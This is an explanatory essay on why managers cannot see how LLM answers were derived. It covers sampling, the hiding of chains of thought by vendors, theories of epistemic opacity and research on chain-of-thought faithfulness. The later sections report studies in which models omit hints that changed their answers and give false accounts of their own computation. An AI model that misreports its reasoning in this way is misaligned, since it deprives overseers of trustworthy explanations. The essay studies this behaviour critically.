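# Managerial opacity toward LLM outputs: why employees receive coherent answers without knowing how they were derived

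## What a manager sees when an employee uses a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text that produces its output piece by piece, basing each piece on the text before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Employees use them to draft memos, summarise contracts, compare offers and write code, and much of this work goes to a manager to approve or sign. The employee usually cannot retrace how the model got from the request to the answer, and the manager, who did not see the exchange, is even less able to. Managerial opacity means that the person responsible for a result cannot follow the steps that led to it quickly enough to be useful.

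In August 2026, according to Gallup's adoption tracker, *Artificial Intelligence*, 16% of US employees used AI daily in their role, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use was higher in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%). These figures are self-reported, from web surveys of a random sample, and "AI" may cover more than language models. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. The searching and writing matter because an employee who has gone through three offers and written them up can normally tell a manager how they compared them. Many managers use the tools themselves. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace*, which draws on a February 2026 survey, reports that where employers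 provide AI tools, 52% of managers use AI at least a few times a week, compared with 46% of employees who manage nobody. But a manager can know the tool without having seen the session behind a particular document.

Suppose a purchasing analyst has offers from three suppliers, A, B and C, and a company rule that delivery must take at most 30 days. The analyst pastes the offers and the rule into an LLM and asks for a recommendation. The LLM returns a well-written memo recommending supplier B. The analyst forwards it to a manager, who has to approve the purchase.

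### From prompt to memo

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number. Here the prompt consists of the analyst's request, the 30-day rule and the text of the three offers. All of it must fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at one time.

The numbers then pass through the model's weights. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Working Limitations of Large Language Models* describes an LLM as essentially a model for predicting the next element in a sequence of words. The weights are the adjustable numbers it uses to make those predictions. In training, the developer's software runs huge quantities of text through the model, compares each prediction with the token that came next in the text, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Later rounds of training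 favour answers that people or automatic checks have rated highly. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the analyst's input doesn't change them.

Each pass through the model's weights produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. As an invented example, suppose the memo so far ends with "We recommend supplier", and the probabilities are 0.70 for "B", 0.25 for "A", 0.04 for "C" and 0.01 for all other tokens combined. The software draws one token at random in roughly those proportions, a step engineers call sampling. It then adds the token to the text and runs the computation again for the next one, repeating this several hundred times for a one-page memo.

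Suppose the draw gives "B". Every later token then depends on text that recommends B, so the reasons that follow will most likely support B. If the draw had given "A", the same procedure could have produced a memo for A, quite possibly one that reads just as well. In models that write out some reasoning first, the choice is usually made during that reasoning, but still one token at a time.

Sampling is one reason the same prompt can produce different answers on different days. *Will Large Language Models Really Change How Work Is Done?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, lists this variation among the difficulties for organisations, since two departments can easily produce conflicting reports from the same data. Companies that build their own tools on a model could once reduce the variation through a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before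 sampling. At least one developer is removing that option. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, the company's newer models reject any request that changes the temperature from its default.

A manager cannot read an LLM's derivation the way they could read a spreadsheet. In a spreadsheet, the 30-day rule would be a formula in a cell that tests whether the delivery time exceeds 30, and the manager could click on the cell to see it. An LLM has no such cell. It receives the rule as a handful of tokens, uses its weights to combine them with the rest of the prompt through many layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs a list of probabilities. That arithmetic is the derivation, meaning the computation that in fact produced the answer. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can save the intermediate numbers, but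 they would get an enormous file of unlabelled values for every token, with no line stating that offer B passed the delivery test. Interpretability researchers try to work out what such numbers represent, but a purchasing department cannot quickly apply their methods to a memo.

An article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East calls the process a black box and describes each prompt as travelling a complex path through the model's "corpus of knowledge". This is slightly inaccurate, because unless the product adds a search function, the model answers from its weights and the text in its context window, without consulting a corpus. But the article's practical conclusion still holds. Managers cannot evaluate or control an LLM the way they control conventional automation, which has a fixed input, an explicit process and one correct outcome.

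### Four texts that users confuse

What people get in place of the derivation is text. Four sorts of it are in circulation, and users readily mistake one for another.

The final answer is the memo itself. It probably contains reasons, perhaps that B combines a low price with prompt delivery. The model generated those reasons in the same way as the recommendation, and they are not a record of the computation.

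The chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. According to Anthropic, the model uses it to restate the problem, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon approaches that fail. The model samples these tokens like any others, and they can improve the final answer because they become part of the text it depends on. Reasoning can also make up most of the output. In a sample log in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, and harder problems can take tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. It is difficult to tell whether the reasoning includes the considerations that actually determined the answer, and doing so requires experiments.

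Many products show a summary of the model's chain of thought instead of the chain of thought itself. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, so an analyst who opens the panel marked "Thinking" is reading one model's summary of another's chain of thought. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for the capital of France, and the model answers with one sentence naming Paris. The summary is a short first-person paragraph about the city's history, art and culture, and about perhaps adding a hint of its charm, which the answer doesn't do. Because the summary reads like a train of thought, a reader could easily mistake it for the original.

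Finally, the manager asks the analyst why B won. The analyst types the question into the same chat and gets a list of reasons, which the model produces in a fresh run on a longer prompt. What that prompt contains differs by developer. OpenAI describes its system as carrying earlier inputs and outputs into each new turn of a conversation and discarding the reasoning. The model would then produce its explanation from the offers, the rule and its finished memo, all of which the analyst also has, without the reasoning that preceded the memo. Anthropic's newer models keep the earlier reasoning in the context window by default. In the version of Google's interface that stores nothing between requests, the model has access to earlier reasoning only if the customer's software sends back an encrypted copy. Even when the earlier reasoning is available, the explanation may be accurate but is new text,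 generated after the decision in answer to a request for reasons.

### What the developers show

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full chain of thought on the hosted models their guides cover, and offer at most a summary.

Anthropic's guide is the most explicit and recent of them. No setting returns the raw text of the model's reasoning. A programmer can choose a summary or an empty field, and the empty field is the default on the newer models. Each response also includes the full reasoning in encrypted form. The customer's software can send this back to Anthropic's server, which decrypts it so that the model can continue from it. Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in its answer may not work either, since some models refuse such requests. In the Claude app, which an employee is likely to use, the summary appears in an expandable "Thinking" section above the response.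 Sometimes Anthropic's safety systems flag something in the reasoning, and the section breaks off with a notice that the rest is unavailable.

When Anthropic introduced the feature, it chose to show Claude's reasoning in raw form. The first benefit it listed was trust, because people who can observe how Claude thinks can more easily understand and check its answers. Anthropic now shows summaries instead and says this is to prevent misuse. Both reasons may well be sound, but by the company's own earlier argument, the change made answers harder to check.

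OpenAI's guide, which focuses on GPT-5.5, is similar. The company does not expose the raw reasoning and provides a summary only if the programmer requests one. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, an older OpenAI guide for its o3 and o4-mini models, gives the reason as "for safety". What an employee sees can also depend on which OpenAI product the employer has bought. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that the summaries had disappeared from the coding tool Codex on 9 July 2026, while the paid programming interface still supplied them. This is one customer's report, but it links to others who had the same problem.

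According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 series return only the final output by default. A programmer can turn on summaries of the reasoning, but a summary may be empty, for instance when the request was simple. As at Anthropic, the response also includes the reasoning itself in encrypted form.

All three companies charge for the full reasoning, including the part nobody outside can read, so a customer knows how long the hidden text was. Anthropic states that summarisation preserves the key ideas, and Google advises programmers to study the summaries to see how Gemini arrived at its conclusion. A customer cannot test how well the summaries represent the reasoning without seeing the original.

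An employer can get around the restriction by running gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download. These models return the raw chain of thought, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains, and the employer can store all of it. OpenAI advises against showing that text to end users, so the analyst may still get only a summary, but the employer now decides what to show.

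### Who has which text

For the supplier memo, produced on a hosted model, the distribution looks roughly like this:

| | Offers and prompt | Memo | Summary of the reasoning | Full chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Yes | Yes | If the product displays it | No |
| Manager | If the analyst attaches them | Yes | If the analyst copies it | No |
| Employer's IT staff | If their systems log them | If their systems log it | If they request and store it | Encrypted at most |
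| Model's developer | Yes, while processing | Yes, while processing | Yes, while processing | Yes, while processing |

Only the developer can access the full reasoning, and some customers' contracts limit that access to the time the request is being processed because the developer keeps nothing afterward. For these customers, OpenAI can send the encrypted reasoning to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. The employer then stores text it cannot decrypt. The developer also has the model's weights and could record the intermediate numbers, but these would give its engineers only the arithmetic described above, not a plain explanation of why the answer favored B.

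The records available to IT staff depend on how the analyst reached the model. If the company built its own tool, its logs can hold the prompt, the answer, the token counts and the encrypted block. If the analyst used a subscription product, the staff have only what the vendor provides. OpenAI, for example, lists workspace analytics, a Compliance API and audit events in its documentation for administrators. These records can help establish who asked what and when, but they do not contain the derivation of the answer.

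Unlike the manager, the analyst has the offers and knows exactly what the prompt included and omitted, though this does not reveal the model's reasoning. The memo does not show whether the analyst used this information to check it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports an experiment in which white-collar workers could use an LLM for a writing task and edit its text before submitting it. Most of those who used it submitted the text unedited. Because the experiment was early and involved a writing task, it is weak evidence of how carefully a purchasing analyst checks delivery times in 2026. Still, the manager cannot rule out being the first person to check the memo closely.

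A statement in the memo that supplier B meets the delivery requirement would look the same whether the model had compared B's delivery time with 30 days or had produced the statement because memos recommending a supplier usually contain one like it. The delivery time is in B's offer, which the analyst did not attach.

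## Opacity: what is unknown, and to whom

Philosophers of science called this condition "epistemic opacity" before language models existed. Paul Humphreys developed the idea for computer simulations, in which a program steps through a mathematical model of, say, a molecule. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives two definitions. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that is relevant to knowledge. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to ever know all those elements.

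Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and a time. It also concerns only the relevant elements of a process, which for Humphreys depend on the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. For the supplier memo, whether anything in the computation compared B's delivery time with 30 days would be relevant, but the voltage in the chips would not.

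An LLM's arithmetic is ordinary multiplication and addition, which a person could in principle do with a pencil, but it would take far too long in practice. A fairly small model might use five billion weights for each token, with one multiplication and one addition per weight. At one operation a second, a person who never slept would need roughly 317 years to produce a single token of the memo. Humphreys calls the idea of working through simulations by hand "a philosophical fantasy", because what counts for him is what people can do in practice.

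A million clerks could calculate that token in about three hours if the work divided up perfectly, but they still wouldn't know why it was "B". In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser describes how Prony used a similar arrangement during the French Revolution to have large mathematical tables calculated by hand. Each human computer needed to understand only her own step, but a master mathematician could survey the whole and check any part of it. An LLM has no such master, because training set its weights and nobody planned the calculation. A supervisor with every clerk's sums could not tell which of them concerned delivery times.

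In *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, a survey of research on explaining LLMs, Herrera (2025) follows Boge in distinguishing two kinds of opacity. Opacity of training comes from choices about data and settings, and developers could reduce it. Opacity of representation comes from how a network encodes what it has learned in its weights and activations, and Herrera treats it as irreducible. That may be too strong. San Pedro García (2024), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which seems right for LLMs because interpretability researchers do recover some of what happens inside them.

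Schliesser's version of the concept is more useful for a manager. His *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) counts a process as opaque when the decision-maker or responsible agent cannot survey, in a timely manner, the steps from a known input to a known and desirable output. This replaces the unnamed person in Humphreys's definition with whoever must decide, and the point in time with something like a deadline. If the purchase order has to go out on Thursday, and a research team could explain the memo by spring, the memo is opaque to the manager on Thursday. Schliesser leaves open whether a process is opaque because of its nature or because of the cost of surveying it. His earlier essay, *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), suggests modelling opacity as a trade-off between that cost and the benefit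 of the output.

One reader of the June post asked whether refrigerators and mountain bikes are opaque too, since most owners don't know how they work. Schliesser answered that it depends on the circumstances, because opacity is relative to the responsible agent. Another reader proposed a different test: whether experts can reconstruct the cause when the thing breaks. For a refrigerator, they usually can. A manager has reason to care about both, because she needs to see enough before she approves something and needs somebody to be able to find out what happened if it fails.

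### Secrecy, lack of skill and error

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity. An algorithm can be opaque because its owner hides it, because people can't read code, or because machine learning at scale works in ways that don't match human reasoning. The third form remains even for someone who has the code and the training to read it. Schliesser treats it as a variant of Humphreys's concept.

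The memo involves all three. The developers keep the full chain of thought secret, and they could end that secrecy by publishing it. But a company that runs gpt-oss on its own machines has the raw reasoning and the weights, and it still cannot tell from them how the model arrived at supplier B.

Expertise reduces opacity more in some systems than in others. In a comment on Schliesser's post, an operations researcher describes how an expert in linear optimisation, a standard method for planning and allocation, can show how the inputs in a particular case combined to give the result. A manager who lacks that expertise can hire someone who has it. A machine-learning course would teach the purchasing analyst about sampling and might improve the analyst's prompts, but even the engineers who build LLMs cannot follow the models' steps in real time.

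Opacity is also different from error. Physicists have long used Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity from many random trials, even though some of these were inscrutable in practice. A spreadsheet in which someone typed 300 instead of 30 is transparent but wrong. Opacity removes one way of telling right answers from wrong ones, which is to examine how they were derived.

The memo's prose makes this easy to forget. Herrera separates plausibility (the explanation convinces its audience) from truthfulness (it agrees with the facts or the source) and faithfulness (it reflects how the model produced the answer). The memo's statement about B's delivery time can be plausible without being true or faithful.

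### How an organisation adds a second layer

Even without an LLM, the manager would not have watched the analyst compare the offers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this kind of ignorance arises when nobody is hiding anything. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure, including its relations with regulators, impedes knowledge of what goes on in the workplace. Division of labour and hierarchy keep knowledge in separate places. Specialists use language that outsiders can't follow. Rules for sharing information can give people so much paperwork that they leave much of it unread, and executive summaries omit details.

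Vaughan's case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, lost with its seven astronauts in January 1986 because of a fault in its solid rocket boosters. For years, the engineers and managers in charge of the boosters had found damage after some flights, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. The US space agency, NASA, had a demanding system of reviews in which outsiders attacked such judgments. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers depended on the booster group's own engineering and briefings. In her words, they "could only challenge what was presented to them". The official inquiry accused managers of breaking rules about reporting safety concerns, but Vaughan found that they had followed them.

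On the evening before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold weather by telephone. The booster contractor's engineers advised against launching. The contractor's staff then left the line to confer, and its managers overruled the engineers and came back recommending launch. With no video link, nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected. The engineers did not know that people elsewhere expected the launch to be stopped.

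A purchasing memo has much lower stakes, but it is an executive summary in the same sense. The manager doesn't know whether the analyst pasted in supplier C's revised offer or the old one, or whether the model first recommended supplier A and the analyst ran it again. The LLM adds another layer of opacity. NASA's booster group knew its own analysis, but the analyst who forwards the memo may know only that the model produced it.

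These two layers differ in what it takes to get through them. The manager can lift a good part of the upper one by asking the analyst what went into the prompt. *Collaborative Practice, Epistemic Dependence and Opacity*, a study of the people who process space-telescope images in a long chain of tasks, uses a distinction by the philosopher Susann Wagenknecht that helps here. Dependence on a colleague is translucent if one has the expertise to assess the colleague's work, and opaque if one lacks it. A manager who used to be a buyer depends on the analyst translucently, since she could redo the comparison in an afternoon. Neither of them has the expertise to assess the model's derivation. (They can both still assess its answer, which turns out to matter a good deal.)

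Explaining the model would not remove the upper layer of opacity. A complete account of how the model processed the prompt would not tell the manager that the analyst had left an offer out of it. Cortiñas-Lorenzo, Lindley and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *Through the Looking-Glass* about systems that mine a company's documents to show, for example, who knows about a topic. They argue that people need to know how such a system operates within the organisation and what its use leads to over time, as well as how it works internally.

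Schliesser thinks LLMs intensify an old problem rather than creating a new one. Rulers who could not see everything appointed officials, then appointed auditors because the officials' work was also hard to see. Within such arrangements, LLMs replace steps that someone could have examined. An analyst working by hand would probably have made a table with a column for delivery times, and the manager could have asked to see it.

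### Can the manager justify approving the memo?

A sceptic about LLMs at work could argue like this:

1. A manager must be able to justify what she approves.
2. She can justify it only if she has access to its derivation.
3. The derivations of LLM answers are inaccessible to her.
4. So she cannot justify approving an LLM's answer.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, because the conclusion follows from the premises. The duty to justify is hard to give up, at least if "justify" means having reasons that would satisfy someone entitled to ask, such as an auditor, in proportion to what is at stake. What the law requires of the manager is a separate question. The claim that derivations are inaccessible needs some qualification, because access comes in degrees and a model's written reasoning may reveal part of the derivation. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment.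 But the claim is close enough to true for a manager who has a memo and a few days to decide.

The remaining claim, that she needs the derivation, has some appeal because people tend to expect experts to give reasons that others can check. A structural engineer who chooses a beam can point to the loads, the material and the safety margin, and a colleague can find a mistake in the calculation or argue that the margin is too thin.

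Medicine doesn't fit that expectation well. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still can't say for certain why lithium steadies mood. They were justified because patients got better. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory to be false. If careful testing can justify a treatment that nobody can explain, it can presumably justify an unexplained diagnostic program too. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) report in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that several authors have gone further, suggesting that putting interpretability ahead of accuracy may be a "lethal prejudice".

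Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretability against this charge, partly on practical grounds. They argue that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they cannot, and that an accurate system helps nobody if it isn't used. A different worry seems to me more damaging to the appeal to reliability, and a well-known example from Rich Caruana and colleagues illustrates it.

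A research team's neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, and it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die. The ranking matched the records because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept them alive. A hospital that used the ranking to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger. The team instead chose a less accurate model whose workings they could see and adjust. A system that is reliable on the task it was tested on can still be unsafe for the decision people want to base on it.

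This gap is usually wider with LLMs. The operations researcher who commented on Schliesser's post observes that developers train a conventional machine-learning model to answer one specific question well by a specific measure. They do not train an LLM for the particular problems customers bring to it, such as comparing three suppliers. The vendor can also change the LLM without warning, whereas aspirin has stayed the same molecule.

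A purchasing department could still collect its own evidence. If it checked 60 memos against the offers and found no errors, it could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 5%, provided the later memos resembled the ones it checked. Lowering that bound to 1% would require about 300 memos without an error. Few departments buy enough in a year to produce that many, and the earlier checks might not apply to a new model version.

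The manager can check a single memo more directly, without a derivation or track record. If the manager opens B's offer and finds a delivery time of 26 days, that justifies that part of the recommendation. Mathematicians are in a similar position with proofs that AI finds. Schliesser discusses the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that AI reaches an answer as if by helicopter, without the journey that would have taught people about the terrain. That learning is lost, but a skilled reader can still check the proof, which justifies the theorem regardless of how the AI found it.

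So the premise about access to the derivation is false as stated. A manager needs good evidence that this answer is right, or that this system's answers to questions of this kind are right often enough for the decision at hand. Access to the derivation is only one source of such evidence. The sceptic is still right that a manager who has only the memo, with no offer attached and no record of how earlier memos turned out, cannot justify approving it. The difficulty is greatest for judgments that can't be checked by looking something up, such as which supplier will be easier to work with over five years, because the reasons are then most of what the manager has to go on.

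### Human experts are opaque too

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran raised an objection in the first comment on Schliesser's post, suggesting that much of the opacity in relying on LLMs is the same kind people face when relying on human experts. Schliesser agreed, and had already written that human minds are often opaque to each other in this sense, and partly to themselves. John Zerilli and co-authors argued in 2019 that people apply a double standard by demanding more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. Managers, for example, routinely approve recommendations from experienced buyers without knowing what went on in the buyers' heads.

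One answer is that a manager can question people afterwards. D. S. Battistoli, another commenter, notes that a ruler could send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy had produced some result, and that the truth could in principle be discovered even if informants lied or forgot. The United Nations University's *Rational opacity* (2026) likewise stresses that people can question, appeal and eventually overturn a flawed human judgment. It contrasts such judgments with algorithms that make millions of decisions a day, so its point applies less directly to a memo that a manager can reject.

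This answer is only partly right. A manager can question an LLM too, and a buyer's account of their own reasoning may be as much of an afterthought as the model's. The buyer's advantage is mostly that other evidence can be used to check the account. They may remember whether they opened B's offer, and the manager can consult notes, emails and colleagues. Vaughan reconstructed almost a decade of decisions about the boosters from interviews and more than 200,000 documents. An LLM's part of the work leaves much less evidence of this kind. However, anyone with access to the model can change one offer and ask again in a minute, with no memory of the first answer to influence the second, which is impossible with a buyer.

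Track records give human experts less of an advantage over LLMs than one might expect. A manager who has worked with a buyer for five years knows that the buyer is careful with contracts and too optimistic about delivery. A commenter on Schliesser's post remarks that people have nowhere near this familiarity with AI, and that many who want to use it assume it needs no training period and nothing like peer review. This unfamiliarity results from how organisations have adopted AI. An employer can test an LLM on hundreds of past purchases with known outcomes, which no buyer would accept. Human experts therefore keep this advantage only until somebody does the testing, and they regain at least part of it whenever the model changes.

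Sanctions, such as losing a bonus or a job, give a buyer a reason to take care when recommending a supplier and to admit doubt. An LLM has nothing comparable to lose. The analyst who forwards its memo does, but that threat can only make the analyst check the memo more carefully. It doesn't affect how the LLM derived its answer. It is also unclear how much sanctions achieve with people. Vaughan's article is largely an argument against relying on them to control organisations. In one study she cites, only two of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies contained evidence that people had carefully weighed costs and benefits. At NASA, the staff involved believed they were doing their jobs properly, so fear of punishment would hardly have helped.

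### Finding out what went wrong

The most defensible difference is in how well failures can be investigated. Schliesser compares LLMs with aircraft, which carry recorders so that investigators can trace a crash to its cause. The recorders may not be enough, and investigators often have to reassemble the wreckage as well. He writes that LLMs have no equivalent of these recorders. Investigators can establish how an LLM's output contributed to a disaster, but they may not be able to say with confidence which instructions or internal states caused that output, in which case people learn less from each error.

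If supplier B delivers after 45 days, as its offer had stated, the memo was wrong to say that B met the requirement. The analyst may have pasted in an outdated offer, which the company could check in the logs if it kept them. The model may also have mistaken B's 30-day payment term for its delivery time, or written the sentence because such memos usually contain one. If the analyst runs the same prompt 20 times and three of the memos contain the error, the department knows that the error recurs, but not why. If the vendor has replaced the model in the meantime, the department may not even know whether the original model would repeat the error. A buyer who had made this mistake would probably remember it the next time, but the error doesn't change the model's weights.

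People can still learn from such a case. Schliesser quotes his teacher George Smith, a philosopher who also investigated turbine failures, as saying that when engineers cannot rule out a possible cause of a crash, that alone can be reason enough to guard against it. The purchasing department can likewise guard against all three explanations, without deciding between them, by requiring every memo to come with a copy of the page that gives the delivery time.

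Battistoli goes further than Schliesser and holds that, as far as anyone knows, no auditor could ever map how an LLM produced its outputs. Schliesser does not rule out that the internal steps may become easier to audit. A commenter, SusanC, described a case where something like an audit already works. She was testing an LLM that screened stories for explicit sex, and it passed stories that only implied attraction between the characters. According to its chain of thought, the instruction covered explicit content and there was none. From this she could see that the instruction was at fault and how to rewrite it. Her method requires the full chain of thought, which the large hosted services withhold, and it works only if that text reflects what actually produced the answer.

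## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer

Suppose the purchasing department runs gpt-oss on its own machines, so the analyst can hand over the full chain of thought along with the memo. In outline, the reasoning is that A needs 34 days, which is over the limit. B, at 26 days, and C are both within it, but C costs 9% more, so the choice is B. The manager would probably find this reassuring.

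The chain of thought is legible because the manager can follow every step, and plausible because the steps make a good argument for B. It is faithful only if it names the factors that caused the answer and describes how they affected it. Suppose the analyst's prompt also mentioned that the purchasing director likes working with B, and that the model would have picked C without this remark. The same chain of thought would still be legible and plausible, but it would leave out the reason the model picked B. The manager can judge legibility and plausibility by reading, but someone has to experiment on the model to establish faithfulness.

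### What a faithful explanation has to do

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for faithful reasoning text: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness.

An individual reasoning step is causally irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the model's answer unchanged. In the supplier example, one could edit the chain of thought to say that B needs 62 days, well over the limit, and let the model continue from there. If it still recommends B, the original sentence about delivery did not affect the recommendation.

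Causal dependence means that the conclusion has to come from the reasoning. Barez and colleagues use the example of a right-angled triangle whose short sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, because 25 + 144 = 169, so the perimeter is 30 cm. Suppose a line added to the prompt wrongly gives the sum of the sides as 32. A model may work through the geometry correctly, then copy 32 from the prompt into its last step without mentioning the added line.

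A chain of thought is complete only if it includes every factor that was critical to the answer. The one that omits the director's preference is therefore incomplete. Barez and colleagues ask only for a simplified causal account that gets the important parts right, so the text doesn't have to list billions of multiplications.

Soundness means that the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or the relevant law. "B needs 45 days, so it meets the 30-day limit" is unsound. This condition fits awkwardly with the others, because a model might really have made that mistake, and a chain of thought that included it would then accurately show how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues recognize this and say that soundness is not a strict requirement, but they later call the four conditions jointly necessary. A manager does better to judge soundness separately, because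 an unsound step is a reason to doubt the answer whether or not the model relied on it.

Many researchers who work with chains of thought assume that the written reasoning reflects the model's computation. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 that mentioned chains of thought in their abstracts, and had GPT-4o sort them by how much they relied on the reasoning as an explanation. In 217 of them (21.7%), the method or a safety argument would fail if the assumption were false. Another 15.2% presented the reasoning as an explanation, but their methods and arguments did not depend on it. The share that depended on the assumption was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robots (14 of 37). GPT-4o worked from excerpts, partly selected by keyword, so the overall figure is approximate. Still, a company's purchasing department is unlikely to be stricter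 about this assumption than researchers who study the technique.

### Planted hints

The usual experiment is a counterfactual test, in which a researcher changes one feature of the input and checks whether the model's answer changes. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to an option the model didn't choose. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

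Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023, described by Barez and colleagues. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts whose example questions all had the correct option in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and argued in detail for the wrong options. Both models are obsolete, and neither had the training that now makes models reason at length before they answer.

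*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether reasoning models acknowledge hints that change their answers. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Someone reading the reasoning in these cases would therefore usually not have learned that the hint had affected the answer.

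These percentages vary between tests of the same model. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 39% of the time in one set of tests, but Chua and Evans, also in 2025, found a rate of 59%. They found a rate of 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked the same training in reasoning. The experiments do show that a model can write a coherent argument for an answer while leaving out something that influenced its choice, and that this happens often enough to matter.

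The analyst could run the same test on the supplier memo by deleting the remark about the director, running the prompt several times and checking whether the model still picks B. But this only tests the factors that somebody thinks to change.

### What happens inside the model

A counterfactual test can show that a hint affected the answer without showing how the model used it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a more direct method. Researchers looked for features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) and traced how these influenced one another while Claude 3.5 Haiku carried out simple tasks.

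In one task, the model added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It used two routes in parallel, one estimating the size of the sum and the other working out its last digit exactly, and combined them to get 95. According to Barez and colleagues, part of this process resembled a lookup table, with features for something like adding a number near 36 to a number near 60.

The researchers then asked the model how it had reached the answer, and it described the method taught in schools of adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such guidance. The school method correctly gives 95, but someone who read the explanation would not learn how the model had added the numbers.

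This was an explanation the model gave after answering, like the one the analyst gets by asking the chat why B won. Anthropic's researchers also looked at reasoning that came before the answer, with mixed results. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, they found features for the intermediate step the model wrote down, the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation they found no trace of. When given a hint about the final answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint. In one case the hint was 4, and the model gave the cosine as 0.8, a value that would lead to 4.

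This evidence is more direct than a hint test, but it covers very little. Anthropic concedes that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it reveals may be an artefact of the tools. Finding no trace of a calculation is therefore weaker evidence than finding one. In 2025, a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours to analyse, and the supplier prompt contains three whole offers. (Success at tracing a computation also doesn't guarantee success at predicting what the model will do next.)

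### Which steps changed the answer

Even when the reasoning as a whole contributes to an answer, a reader may still want to know which steps mattered, and some chains of thought have hundreds. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measures the importance of each step by rerunning the model from different points in its reasoning.

They cut a chain of thought off after some step and have the model continue from there 50 times. The fraction of continuations that end in the original answer is an estimate of V(s), where s stands for the prompt and all the reasoning so far. Then they add the next step, a, and repeat the procedure, which gives Q(s, a). The importance of the step is the difference between the two, which they call its advantage:

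A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly and should check again. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both sentences look like routine self-checking, but the first didn't change the probability of the final answer. The second led the model to use the wrong sign in the point's position and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%, or from 26 to 47 out of 50 continuations.

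An answer can depend on a step that has zero advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. Each intermediate result is necessary, but writing it down doesn't change the odds because the model would have produced it anyway. Likewise, if the model compares B's 26 days with the limit in every run, the line making that comparison has no advantage even though the recommendation depends on it. The measure therefore identifies steps that change the odds, but it can miss other reasons for the answer.

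Deleting a step instead, as the condition of causal relevance suggests, also has problems. Lanham and colleagues removed the line "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. The line may have had no effect on the answer, or the model may have reached 12 by another route once the line was gone. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that models often have several routes to the same result. An edited chain of thought can also be text the model would never have produced, so the model's response to it may not be representative of its usual behavior.

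Du and colleagues also tested whether the important steps can be identified from their wording. Only about 2% of the steps written by a small Qwen model were consequential, meaning that they shifted the odds by more than ten percentage points. Other language models, trained for the task, tried to identify these steps from the text. Among the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential when the final answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% were when it was right. Measurement noise explains little of the failure when the final answer was right, since even with that noise a perfect judge could have reached about 72%. A manager who tries to pick out the decisive sentence in a chain of thought is attempting the same task at which these trained models mostly failed. Du and colleagues did not test human readers, who may do better or worse.

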